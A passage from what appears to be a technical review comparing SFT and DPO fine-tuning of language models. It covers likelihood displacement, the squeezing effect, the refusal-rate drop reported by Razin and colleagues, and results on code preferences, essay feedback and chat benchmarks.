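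The false lesson does no lasting harm on this prompt, because with enough training SFT would give A a probability of 1 and the model would always answer well. It does harm on new prompts, where the model has to rely on what it learned about A's features. Suppose the answers are summaries of a hospital note, and a summary's score is a weighted sum of two features, whether it mentions a changed medication, as A and B do, and whether it opens with a particular stock phrase, as A and C do. SFT changes each weight in proportion to A's value for the feature minus the model's average value, which is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 for both features, so the model learns to favour the stock phrase as strongly as the medication. DPO changes each weight in proportion to A's value minus C's, which is 1 for the medication and 0 for the phrase.

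DPO's advantage depends on which answer is rejected. If the pair had rejected D, which lacks both features, DPO would have taught both equally, as SFT does. SFT can also be less crude than the four-score example implies, because training on one answer slightly raises the probability of similar ones (Ren and Sutherland, 2024, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*). B may therefore gain if it resembles A closely enough.

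### Both answers can lose probability

The drawback of DPO is that its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. In the three-answer example from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, the reference model gives the chosen, rejected and unjudged answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The loss reaches zero at 0.2, 0 and 0.8, where the chosen answer has lost a third of its probability. Different probabilities can also give the same loss before it reaches zero. With beta at 0.1, the loss is 0.51 for probabilities of 0.2, 0.002 and 0.798, and also for 0.45, 0.0045 and 0.5455, because the chosen answer is 100 times as probable as the rejected one in both cases.

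The example shows what the loss permits, not necessarily what training produces. If each answer had its own independent score, as in the four-answer example, DPO on a single pair would always make the chosen answer more probable. In a real language model, all answers share the same weights, so an update for one changes others. Kim and colleagues observed that after one step on a single pair, the chosen answer and another similar in meaning gained probability, the rejected answer lost it, and unrelated answers barely changed. After one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the chosen answers lost probability.

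There is also a statistical reason to expect such losses. Suppose the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model produces, as they may be after SFT on those same answers. Their average log-ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p)$$

which can never be positive, so any change to the model lowers it. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this argument to Rafailov and colleagues, who concluded that a fall is inevitable. That goes too far for real data, since judges pick the chosen answers for their quality and they need not be typical of the reference model.

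### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland call their account of where the probability goes the squeezing effect. A rejected answer is a sequence of tokens. Once it diverges from the chosen answer, the model is predicting the next token after text that only the rejected answer contains, so the two halves of the DPO update no longer cancel. At such a position, DPO lowers the score of the rejected token $r$ and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability:

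$$\Delta s_i \propto p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = r]$$

Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rejected token is the last. An update of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The most likely token gains about ten percentage points, while the rejected token loses less than one. Nearly all the gain comes from the other two tokens, which no pair had rejected. If the rejected token had been the one at 0.20, about four-fifths of the gain would have come from it.

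Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that such an update lowers the probability of the rejected label and raises that of the most likely other label. They find that this squeeze tends to be stronger when the model is already confident and the rejected answer is already improbable. The push against a rejected token is proportional to $1-p_r$, which approaches 1 as the token becomes less likely, so only the factor $\sigma(-m)$ slows the update. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise reports that squeezing occurs in models that handle images and text when the rejected answer is too easy to reject.

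In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), training a 410-million-parameter model with DPO on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35. The margin between them grew by more than 14, but the chosen answers became nearly 150,000 times less probable. The log-probability of the most likely output rose by 5.85, so probability became more concentrated on that output. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration in reinforcement learning, where it makes a model's answers less varied.

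*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* repeats Ren and Sutherland's measurements on programs. The researchers trained small coding models on 2,500 preference pairs and, every 100 updates, measured the average log-probability of several kinds of answer for 500 of the prompts. SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen programs throughout training. DPO lowered the log-probability of every kind of answer they tracked, and it lowered that of the chosen programs even when it was run after SFT.

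For the task of writing fast code, the tracked answers included programs more efficient than the chosen ones. The paper argues that DPO helps by moving probability from good examples to better ones. If so, these more efficient programs should have gained probability, but they lost it too. The most likely program may still have been a fast one that the researchers did not track.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

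Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that displacement can happen even with short answers and few pairs. They asked models to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, measured where the chosen token's probability had fallen furthest.

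| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of "yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

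Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, it is benign if "Yes" loses probability to another spelling of "yes". They found that when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

In their explanation, a model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by the inner product of this embedding and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose that token vectors have two coordinates, for how negative and how emphatic a word is, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (-1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the direction is (-0.5, -1). Adding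 this vector to the hidden embedding changes the score of "No" by -0.5, of "Never" by -1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both because it is even less like "Never" than "No" is. Training also changes the token vectors, which this example holds fixed.

Ren and Sutherland regard these findings as consistent with their own, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon. But the two accounts can make different predictions about which answers gain probability. In OLMo, "No" was the most likely token before DPO, so squeezing towards the most likely answer should have raised its probability. Its probability fell instead, which the geometry of the vectors explains. Both effects probably operate in ordinary training, with squeezing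 mattering more when the rejected answer is improbable.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. They ran DPO separately on groups with different scores, each containing 512 pairs. The chosen answers gained probability in the groups with low scores, but lost it as scores rose, with the largest losses at the highest scores.

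Similar wording did not predict displacement in these experiments. When the researchers grouped pairs by edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, the chosen answers gained probability in almost every group. In the hospital example, the most useful rejected summary differed from the chosen one by one sentence about medication. Such a pair would not necessarily cause displacement, but a developer would have to compute its CHES score to find out.

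### Training a model to refuse

Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request from the model and preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to rank them. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

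The criterion was fairly clear, since a refusal is easy to recognise, but most of the pairs did not contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Training on a pair of two refusals lowers the probability of one refusal without showing the model an example of what it should avoid. As with "No" and "Never", part of the lost probability went to the opposite kind of answer. The refusal rate also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, and when they trained only on pairs of compliant answers.

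These models were trained only to refuse, which makes the result striking, but it does not show that displacement usually does harm. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may well be harmless there. Such tasks have many good answers, and a model that becomes less likely to give one may become more likely to give another.

### Adding an SFT term

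A common repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the SFT term. In the three-answer example, the probabilities 0.2, 0 and 0.8 now incur an SFT loss of 1.61, multiplied by $\lambda$. The total loss is zero only if the chosen answer has a probability of 1. The cost is that SFT's false lesson returns. In the four-answer example, the combined loss pushes B down by $0.3\lambda$, where DPO alone left it untouched. The repair therefore suits tasks where the chosen answer is about as good as any other, and it may hold the model back where the examples are mediocre.

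In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more than the combined loss did. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, and keeping more brought the drop back. DPO also worked without displacement on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from a range of other models.

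*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* varies the weight during training, in a method it calls adaptive preference optimisation (APO):

$$L_{\text{APO}} = \alpha L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen answer's tokens. The loss is mostly SFT when these probabilities are low and shifts towards DPO as they rise. This shift can happen while the whole answer is still improbable. For example, if an answer has forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, $\alpha$ is 0.9, but the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.015. In the experiment on fast code, APO raised the probability of the chosen programs and gave the more efficient programs a higher probability than SFT alone did. *Gradient-Gated DPO* leaves out the SFT term and instead weakens the gradient that lowers a rejected answer's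 probability once that probability is very low.

### Covering all good answers or settling on some

SFT and DPO also differ when a model cannot match the target distribution exactly. Let $p$ be the model's distribution and $q$ the target. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \| p)$, up to a constant, when its examples come from $q$. This divergence is large if the model gives little probability to anything common in the target, so researchers call the objective mode-covering (a mode is a peak of a distribution). The RLHF objective behind DPO instead contains $\mathrm{KL}(p \| q)$, where $q$ is the reward-adjusted model $p^*$. This divergence is large if the model often produces answers that are rare in the target. A model can keep it fairly low by producing only one kind of good answer, so this objective is mode-seeking.

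The table gives an example with two kinds of good answer and one bad kind. Suppose a limited model can learn only one of the two distributions shown below the target.

| | Good, first kind | Good, second kind | Bad | $\mathrm{KL}(q \| p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p \| q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $q$ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Spread out | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Concentrated | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.04 | 0.54 |

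The spread-out model scores better under the mode-covering objective, although 40% of its answers are bad. The concentrated model scores better under the mode-seeking objective. It gives bad answers only 3% of the time, but it almost never gives the second kind of good answer. A model that could match the target would do so under either objective. DPO may be only partly mode-seeking, because its loss compares fixed pairs and does not average over the model's own answers.

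Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) used this distinction in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* to explain when preference methods beat SFT on the preferred answers. Their experiments covered small decision problems with known rewards, synthetic language tasks and full-scale chat training. A negative gradient, which explicitly pushes the model away from poor answers, generally helped, as did on-policy data, which consists of answers sampled from the model during training. DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient. The benefits were greatest when the reference model was unlikely to produce the best answers. When it was already likely to produce them, SFT on fixed data could work well.

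This is an alternative to the explanation based on clear criteria, because it depends on how often a particular model already produces good answers. It fits the infection task of Savage and colleagues, where the SFT model was right on almost every passage and DPO added nothing. It also predicts that DPO would add little on a task with vague criteria if the SFT model already answered well most of the time, and could help on a task with a strict rule if the model rarely satisfied that rule.

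Later work complicates the advice on both features. Pan and colleagues found that continued SFT on the chosen answers achieved most of DPO's gain, so the improvement does not always come from a negative gradient. Ren and Sutherland explain that on-policy data should reduce squeezing because a model rarely assigns very low probability to its own samples. But the refusal pairs of Razin and colleagues also came from the model being trained, and training on them did serious damage. Sampling both answers from one model avoids improbable rejected answers, but the two answers can be too similar.

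Kim and colleagues report a modest benefit from using the model's own samples only as chosen answers. They started with an 8-billion-parameter SFT model and replaced the chosen answers in a standard dataset with the model's samples that a reward model scored highest. The DPO model trained on these new pairs won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. A second round, with new samples from the improved model, won 52.1% against the first round and 58.6% against the model trained on the original pairs. The second round also added another stage of training, so better answers may not explain all of its lead.

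### Reframing how people explain events

Two studies from 2026 compare SFT and DPO on free text where many answers are acceptable. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to rewrite how a person explains a bad event. For example, a rewrite might replace a lasting personal failing that affects everything with a temporary and specific outside cause. An evaluator model scores each rewrite from 1 to 5 on the shift in explanation, avoidance of catastrophising, constructive coping and coherence.

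To build preference pairs, the researchers sampled several rewrites for each prompt and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest. They then compared DPO on these pairs with SFT on the chosen rewrites alone, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The paper's appendix gives these average scores:

| Quality | Original model | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in explanation | 4.153 | 4.233 (+0.080) | 4.653 (+0.500) |
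| Avoidance of catastrophising | 3.900 | 4.015 (+0.115) | 4.220 (+0.320) |
| Constructive coping | 3.513 | 3.658 (+0.145) | 4.208 (+0.695) |
| Coherence | 4.732 | 4.542 (-0.191) | 4.816 (+0.084) |

DPO improved the first three qualities roughly three to six times as much as SFT did. One likely reason is that the chosen rewrites were sampled from existing models, so SFT could at best teach the model to write like the better samples. DPO also taught the model what separated the best samples from the worst, and could move it further in that direction. Because both rewrites in a pair came from the same sampling process, they probably differed less in style than a strong model's rewrite would from a weak model's.

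The result supports the idea that rejected answers help when many answers are acceptable. It gives weaker support to the idea that DPO helps because criteria are abstract, since the evaluator used a detailed written scale. For example, the top score for coping requires specific, actionable strategies clearly tied to the problem.

SFT reduced coherence even though the chosen rewrites had scored well on a scale that included it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, and say DPO avoided it because DPO penalises departures from the reference model. But they used the same settings for both methods, and the settings the appendix lists for DPO include a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and five passes through the data. Using the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the two losses produce gradients that differ in size and shrink at different rates. SFT might have kept its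 coherence with fewer passes or a lower learning rate. The appendix comparison also covers only one model.

Reliance on model judges also limits this comparison. The training labels and the final scores used the same four qualities, so DPO training would have directly rewarded exploiting any weakness in the scale. Qwen 3.5-9B, which scored this comparison, agreed less closely with human raters than the study's two other evaluators did, though its rank correlation of 0.834 was still high. Zhou and colleagues also ran blind comparisons without the scale, in which a domain expert preferred the DPO model's rewrite in 84 of 100 pairs and a different model preferred it in 79. These results make it unlikely that the gain from DPO was only an artefact of scoring, but they do not verify the size of its lead over SFT.

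### Comments on student essays

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to comment on student essays, using comments by experienced teachers. After SFT, the models copied surface features of the teachers' comments. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the models' comments, compared with 27% of the teachers', and the models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. They relied on stock expressions such as "Why is this relevant?", which could be acceptable as feedback in general but unhelpful for the particular essay. About 75% of their comments were accurate, down from 88% for Llama and 82% for Qwen before training.

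We would expect this from the stock phrase in the hospital example. A teacher's question is useful because it rests on a judgement about the essay, but the example comment contains only the question. The overshoot from 27% to 41.5% is harder to explain, since SFT should roughly match the frequencies in its data. Part of it may arise because the analysis counted only acceptable comments. A vague question makes no claim about the essay, so it is less likely than a specific criticism to be rejected as inaccurate.

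DPO did not solve the problem. Its training loss collapsed almost immediately, and the mix of comment types hardly changed. Each pair set a teacher's comment against a model's comment on the same essay, and the two differed so much in style that the model could tell them apart without learning anything about teaching. This is like rejecting D in the hospital example. DPO gained little with these pairs, although by the clinical pattern it should have an advantage on essay feedback, where quality is abstract. After DPO, about 82% of the Llama model's comments were accurate, a lower share than before training.

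The study's other task was to write mathematics problems for a given school unit. DPO lowered the share of the Llama model's problems that were solvable from 93% to 76%, while SFT raised it to 95%. Qwen's share fell from 98% to 96% after DPO and stayed at 98% after SFT. Nearly all the human-written problems and most of the model-written ones were solvable, so the preference pairs contained little information about solvability. DPO could therefore make problems less solvable without this affecting its loss.

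The judges and training settings also limit this comparison. A panel of models judged the essay comments, and another model settled most disagreements. The researchers checked the human comments that failed and found that the judges had often penalised forms that are less common in model outputs, such as personal praise and terse corrections. SFT models trained to write like teachers may have lost marks for the same reason. For the essays, SFT used twenty times DPO's learning rate and twice as many passes through the data, after more aggressive DPO settings had produced malformed text. The two losses need different settings, but these gave DPO less opportunity to change the model. For the mathematics problems, both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is usual for DPO but a fortieth of the usual rate for SFT.

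## Comparisons across code preferences and general benchmarks

Comparing a classification task from one study with a writing task from another is risky because the data, models and settings change along with the criterion. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* comes closer to a controlled test because it uses the same programming problems and models throughout while varying the criterion for preferring one program over another. The researchers predicted that SFT would be enough for criteria with a verifiable optimum, and that SFT followed by DPO would do best for the others.

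### Six criteria for the same problems

The problems come from APPS, a collection of programming exercises ranging from introductory to competition level. The researchers used 4,500 problems for training and 500 for testing. They combined the human-written solutions with ten programs per problem from each of three large code models, then built a separate set of preference pairs for each criterion.

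| Criterion | Verifiable optimum, according to the study | Chosen program | Rejected program | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | Highest score on the tests | Lowest score on the tests | 3,868 |
| Security | Yes | No vulnerability | A version with a vulnerability | 3,145 |
| Code smell | Yes | No smell | A smell found by an automatic checker | 9,077 |
| Efficiency | No | Fewest processor instructions | Most processor instructions | 3,358 |
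| Complexity | No | Fewest independent paths | Most independent paths | 3,392 |
| Conciseness | No | Fewest tokens | Most tokens | 3,349 |

The correctness score gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. For security, the researchers had to insert the vulnerabilities themselves, because programming exercises rarely contain any.

The comparison covers six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each trained in three ways: SFT on the chosen programs, DPO on the pairs, and SFT then DPO. Each trained model wrote five programs for every test problem. Pass@5 is the share of problems for which at least one of the five programs passes all the tests. Clean@5, Efficient@5, Simple@5 and Concise@5 also require a passing program to meet the named criterion. For the last three, the program must beat a baseline solution supplied with the problem. One problem changes any of these scores by 0.2 percentage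 points.

The study also reports rates, which exclude programs that fail the tests. The efficiency rate, for example, is the share of passing programs that are more efficient than the baseline. The security rate comes from a separate benchmark. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

| Criterion | Measure | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Pass@5 | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
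| Security | Security rate | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| Code smell | Clean@5 | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| | Clean rate | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Efficiency | Efficient@5 | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| | Efficiency rate | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Complexity | Simple@5 | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| | Simplicity rate | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| Conciseness | Concise@5 | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
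| | Conciseness rate | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The next table adds up the gap across all six models, which together attempted 3,000 problems for each criterion. The gap here is the result for SFT followed by DPO minus the result for SFT alone.

| Criterion | Models that solved more problems after DPO | Change in problems solved, all models | Models with a higher rate after DPO | Average change in rate, in points |
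|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 of 6 | -29 | – | – |
| Security | – | – | 3 of 6 | +0.2 |
| Code smell | 0 of 6 | -26 | 1 of 6 | -1.2 |
| Efficiency | 4 of 6 | -8 | 5 of 6 | +2.6 |
| Complexity | 1 of 6 | -31 | 3 of 6 | +0.3 |
| Conciseness | 4 of 6 | +12 | 6 of 6 | +3.4 |

Good evidence supports the first half of the hypothesis. Adding DPO never raised Pass@5 or Clean@5, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, solved 31 problems after SFT but only 19 after the DPO stage. The DPO stage changed each model's security score by less than one point, raising three and lowering three.

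DPO without SFT did much worse than SFT on security, raising the rate by 0.6 to 3.5 points, compared with 12.8 to 16.6 for SFT. This is surprising, because pairing a secure program with a vulnerable version of itself should isolate what the model needs to learn. DPO may have changed the models too little, but the study doesn't give its learning rates or beta.

The results for the other half are mixed. On efficiency, the DPO stage helped four models by only one or two problems each, and it lowered Magicoder 6.7B's score by 13 problems. On complexity, SFT alone did better in five of the six models. The DPO stage raised the total only on conciseness, with gains of two to six problems in four models. The study reports a single score for each setting, and a fresh sample of five programs per problem could easily reverse a difference of one or two problems.

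### Fewer correct programs, but shorter and faster ones

The rates are more favourable to DPO. The conciseness rate was highest after SFT then DPO for all six models, and the efficiency rate was higher than after SFT alone for five. With Magicoder, the DPO stage raised the efficiency rate from 83.7% to 85.3% but lowered Efficient@5 from 21.0% to 18.4%. When discussing complexity, the researchers suggest this may be because DPO makes the programs that pass simpler but reduces the number that pass.

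A higher rate does not necessarily mean that the model writes better programs, because the two models may solve different problems. Suppose a model solves 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, and beats the baseline on 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. Its rate is 86%. If further training makes it fail ten of the hard problems but leaves both percentages the same, its rate rises to 90%, even though it beats the baseline on 81 problems instead of 86.

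The researchers ran one comparison that avoids this. They took only the problems that all four versions of a model had solved, picked one passing program at random from each version, and counted how often each version had the best one. The version trained with SFT then DPO had it most often, which is the best evidence in the study for the second half of the hypothesis. This comparison also counts any improvement, whereas Efficient@5 gives no credit for speed beyond the baseline. But it covers only problems the original model could already solve, which are probably the easier ones, and it doesn't measure how much better the winning programs were.

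Some of the rates are also based on very few programs. For example, Llama's efficiency rate of 93.8% after SFT followed by DPO would result from 15 successes out of 16.

### All six criteria are exact

Processor instructions, independent paths and tokens can all be counted, so two people using the same tools would rank any two programs the same way. They might not agree on hospital summaries or essay feedback. The study therefore varies whether the optimum is known, but does not test the effect of a vague criterion. Even if its hypothesis had been fully confirmed, the study would not have shown that DPO helps with abstract judgement.

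If clear criteria make SFT sufficient, as Savage and colleagues' wording implies, SFT should have been enough for all six criteria. It nearly was on overall success, which was measured for five of them. In the 30 comparisons across the six models, the DPO stage improved overall success in nine, never by more than six problems, and reduced it in 20. The efficiency and conciseness rates fit the known-optimum account better, since DPO improved them but did not improve the code smell or security rates by more than a fraction of a point.

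Complexity behaves more like the criteria with a known optimum. Before training, 10% to 46% of the models' passing programs were simpler than the baseline. After SFT, 96% to 100% were, which left DPO almost no room to improve the score, as in the infection task. Making those programs simpler still would not raise the score. Efficiency and conciseness have the same problem to a lesser degree. The chosen programs were the best of about 27 per problem, so most of them probably beat the baseline, and a model that only matched them would score close to the maximum.

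The differences between criteria are clearer with APO, the study's combined loss, than with the two-stage recipe. On both efficiency and conciseness, five of the six models solved more problems with APO than with SFT, by up to ten problems on conciseness. Only one model did so on complexity, and none did on correctness or code smell. APO's SFT term may explain why the gains on efficiency and conciseness came without the large drop seen in Magicoder.

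However, the efficiency figures for APO call for some caution. Three of them (3.1%, 6.9% and 21.9%) cannot be shares of 500 problems, because any such share is a multiple of 0.2%.

The study has no continued-SFT control. For five of the criteria, SFT then DPO took 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as SFT alone, and for code smell it took nearly eight times as long. More SFT might have produced some of the shorter programs and caused some of the loss in correctness.

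### A study in which DPO wins on correctness

Yu and Lyu (2026), in *SkelDPO*, report results that conflict with the first half of the hypothesis. Their own method extends DPO, but they also compare two simpler baselines, SFT on fast programs and DPO on pairs intended to teach both correctness and speed. They tested five code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of Python tasks, Mercury (256 tasks) and ENAMEL (142 tasks).

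The DPO baseline passed more tasks than the SFT baseline in all ten comparisons. Its lead was small on Mercury, at one to about six tasks, and ranged from two to ten tasks on ENAMEL.

| Model | Mercury, tasks passed: SFT | Mercury, tasks passed: DPO | Mercury, speed score: SFT | Mercury, speed score: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.89% | 38.28% | 25.50 | 28.19 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 42.58% | 43.36% | 28.91 | 29.14 |
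| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 67.97% | 69.92% | 48.72 | 50.39 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 46.48% | 46.86% | 32.31 | 32.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.03% | 59.27% | 42.49 | 43.70 |

The speed score is the percentile a program reaches among reference solutions to the same task. If failed programs score zero, as the figures suggest, dividing the speed score by the share of tasks passed gives the average percentile of the correct programs. For the smallest Qwen model, this average is 67 with SFT and 74 with DPO. For the other four models, the two methods differ by less than one point. In those four, DPO's higher speed scores came almost entirely from producing more correct programs, the opposite of what the APPS study found.

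Differences in the training data may explain part of the conflict. Each efficiency pair in the APPS study contained two correct programs, so these pairs gave DPO no direct signal against incorrect ones. The DPO baseline in *SkelDPO* is meant to prefer correct programs to incorrect ones as well as fast programs to slow ones. The paper's SFT baseline was trained on programs selected for speed and none that failed, so DPO had more information about correctness. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correctness pairs in the APPS study also contrasted correct programs with incorrect ones, and DPO still trailed SFT there.

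### A chat model that improved at writing

Developers of general chat models often report scores before and after DPO on many kinds of task. These reports cover more subjects than the code studies, but the preference pairs are usually concentrated on some of the tasks, so comparisons between tasks are uneven.

In their report on Index-1.9B, Li and colleagues give scores for five kinds of prompt, using their own benchmark of just over 300 prompts and a three-point scale.

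| Kind of prompt | SFT | SFT then DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 | +0.124 |
| Open-ended questions | 2.695 | 2.735 | +0.040 |
| Following instructions | 2.143 | 2.178 | +0.035 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 | +0.012 |
| Knowledge questions | 2.218 | 2.123 | -0.095 |

The order fits their claim that DPO helps most where a judge can rank answers but could not list all the good ones. But their 100,000 or more preference pairs targeted writing, instruction following and safety, so writing may have improved most because the model trained on it, regardless of the criterion. Testing the claim would require a comparable number of pairs for knowledge questions, with plausible wrong answers as the rejected ones.

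Li and colleagues describe the knowledge score as essentially unchanged and count the rise in the open-ended question score as an improvement, but the knowledge score fell by more than twice as much as the open-ended score rose. If the five categories are about equal in size, each has some 60 prompts, so the fall in knowledge is equivalent to losing one point on about six answers, and the rise in writing to gaining one point on seven or eight. Both changes are small enough that the choice of prompts could matter.

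Li and colleagues' experience with safety pairs suggests one way DPO can damage abilities it does not target. They first used human-written refusals as the chosen answers. The SFT model assigned these low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other things it had learned. They then used a system message to make the SFT model write its own refusals, which avoided both problems. Both versions used the same criterion, so only the source of the chosen answers changed the outcome.

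### Benchmarks with answer keys

In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) describe Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a particular focus on Russian. For DPO, they used a public collection of preference pairs and added some of the SFT model's own answers as rejected ones. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 7B on 13 benchmarks, after SFT on about 200,000 chat examples and then after DPO on 63,000 chat preference pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) gives similar results for Llama 3 8B. The table shows each DPO model's score minus the corresponding SFT model's, in percentage points.

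| Benchmark | What it tests | Gamayun 1.5B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | +0.2 | -1.0 | -0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | +1.1 | +1.2 | +5.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | +1.7 | +0.4 | +3.5 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | – | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | – | +1.1 | +8.2 |
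| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | +15.5 | – | – |

All of these benchmarks have answer keys or automatic checks, so if the clinical pattern held, DPO would add little to any of them. MMLU scores did stay flat, but this may have little to do with clear criteria, since pairs of chat answers are unlikely to teach a model much about law or chemistry that it did not already know. DPO mostly helped on the other benchmarks, in a few cases by a lot. *LSC-DPO* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of preference training on such benchmarks varies by task and model family. The gains also don't require pairs about the task itself. In *RoadMapper* (2026), a system that plans how to solve research problems, DPO raised Qwen3-32B's score on a set of basic coding tasks from 69.56% to 71.90%.

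The way these tests score answers may favour DPO. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the model only assigns probabilities to the listed options, and the test program adjusts these for length and takes the highest as the model's answer. If DPO lowers the probability of the right option by a factor of ten and that of every wrong option by a factor of twenty, the score can improve even though the right option has become less likely. When the model writes freely, some of the lost probability could go to a worse answer that is not on the list. Code tests reveal this problem because the model has to write the whole program, which may be why DPO looks worse in the APPS study than on these benchmarks.

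Saeidi and colleagues conclude that preference methods do little to improve reasoning, but an error in one of their tables understates DPO's average. The table gives 65.64 for DPO on seven reasoning benchmarks, against 66.09 for SFT. The seven DPO scores actually average 68.29. The printed figure matches the average of two question-answering benchmarks in another table, so it is probably a copying error. About two-thirds of the corrected 2.2-point gain comes from one benchmark, where the model judges whether statements about sport are plausible and the score rose from 61.76 to 72.31. Because each question has only two possible answers, a change in how readily the model answers "plausible" could account for much of that rise.

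Their experiments without a prior SFT stage reverse the clinical pattern. DPO applied directly to the base model beat SFT on MMLU (63.14 to 60.92) and school mathematics, but lost on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades chat answers and quality is much less clearly defined. The base model probably needed SFT to learn how to hold a conversation, which the tests with answer keys did not require. SFT may also have made the model lose some knowledge. The tables omit the base model's own scores, so they don't show whether DPO improved its knowledge or left it unchanged.

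Saeidi and colleagues avoided the first difficulty by starting from a model that could already chat, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. They gave one copy more SFT and another DPO, using the same two chat datasets as before. The two copies scored almost the same on MT-Bench, with 7.47 out of 10 for SFT and 7.51 for DPO. On TruthfulQA, which has an answer key, DPO scored 68.22 and SFT 49.46. This comparison resembles a continued-SFT control, except that the two copies learned from different data, so the large gap on TruthfulQA could come from the content of the preference data as well as from the loss.

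### IFEval and constraints that a program can check

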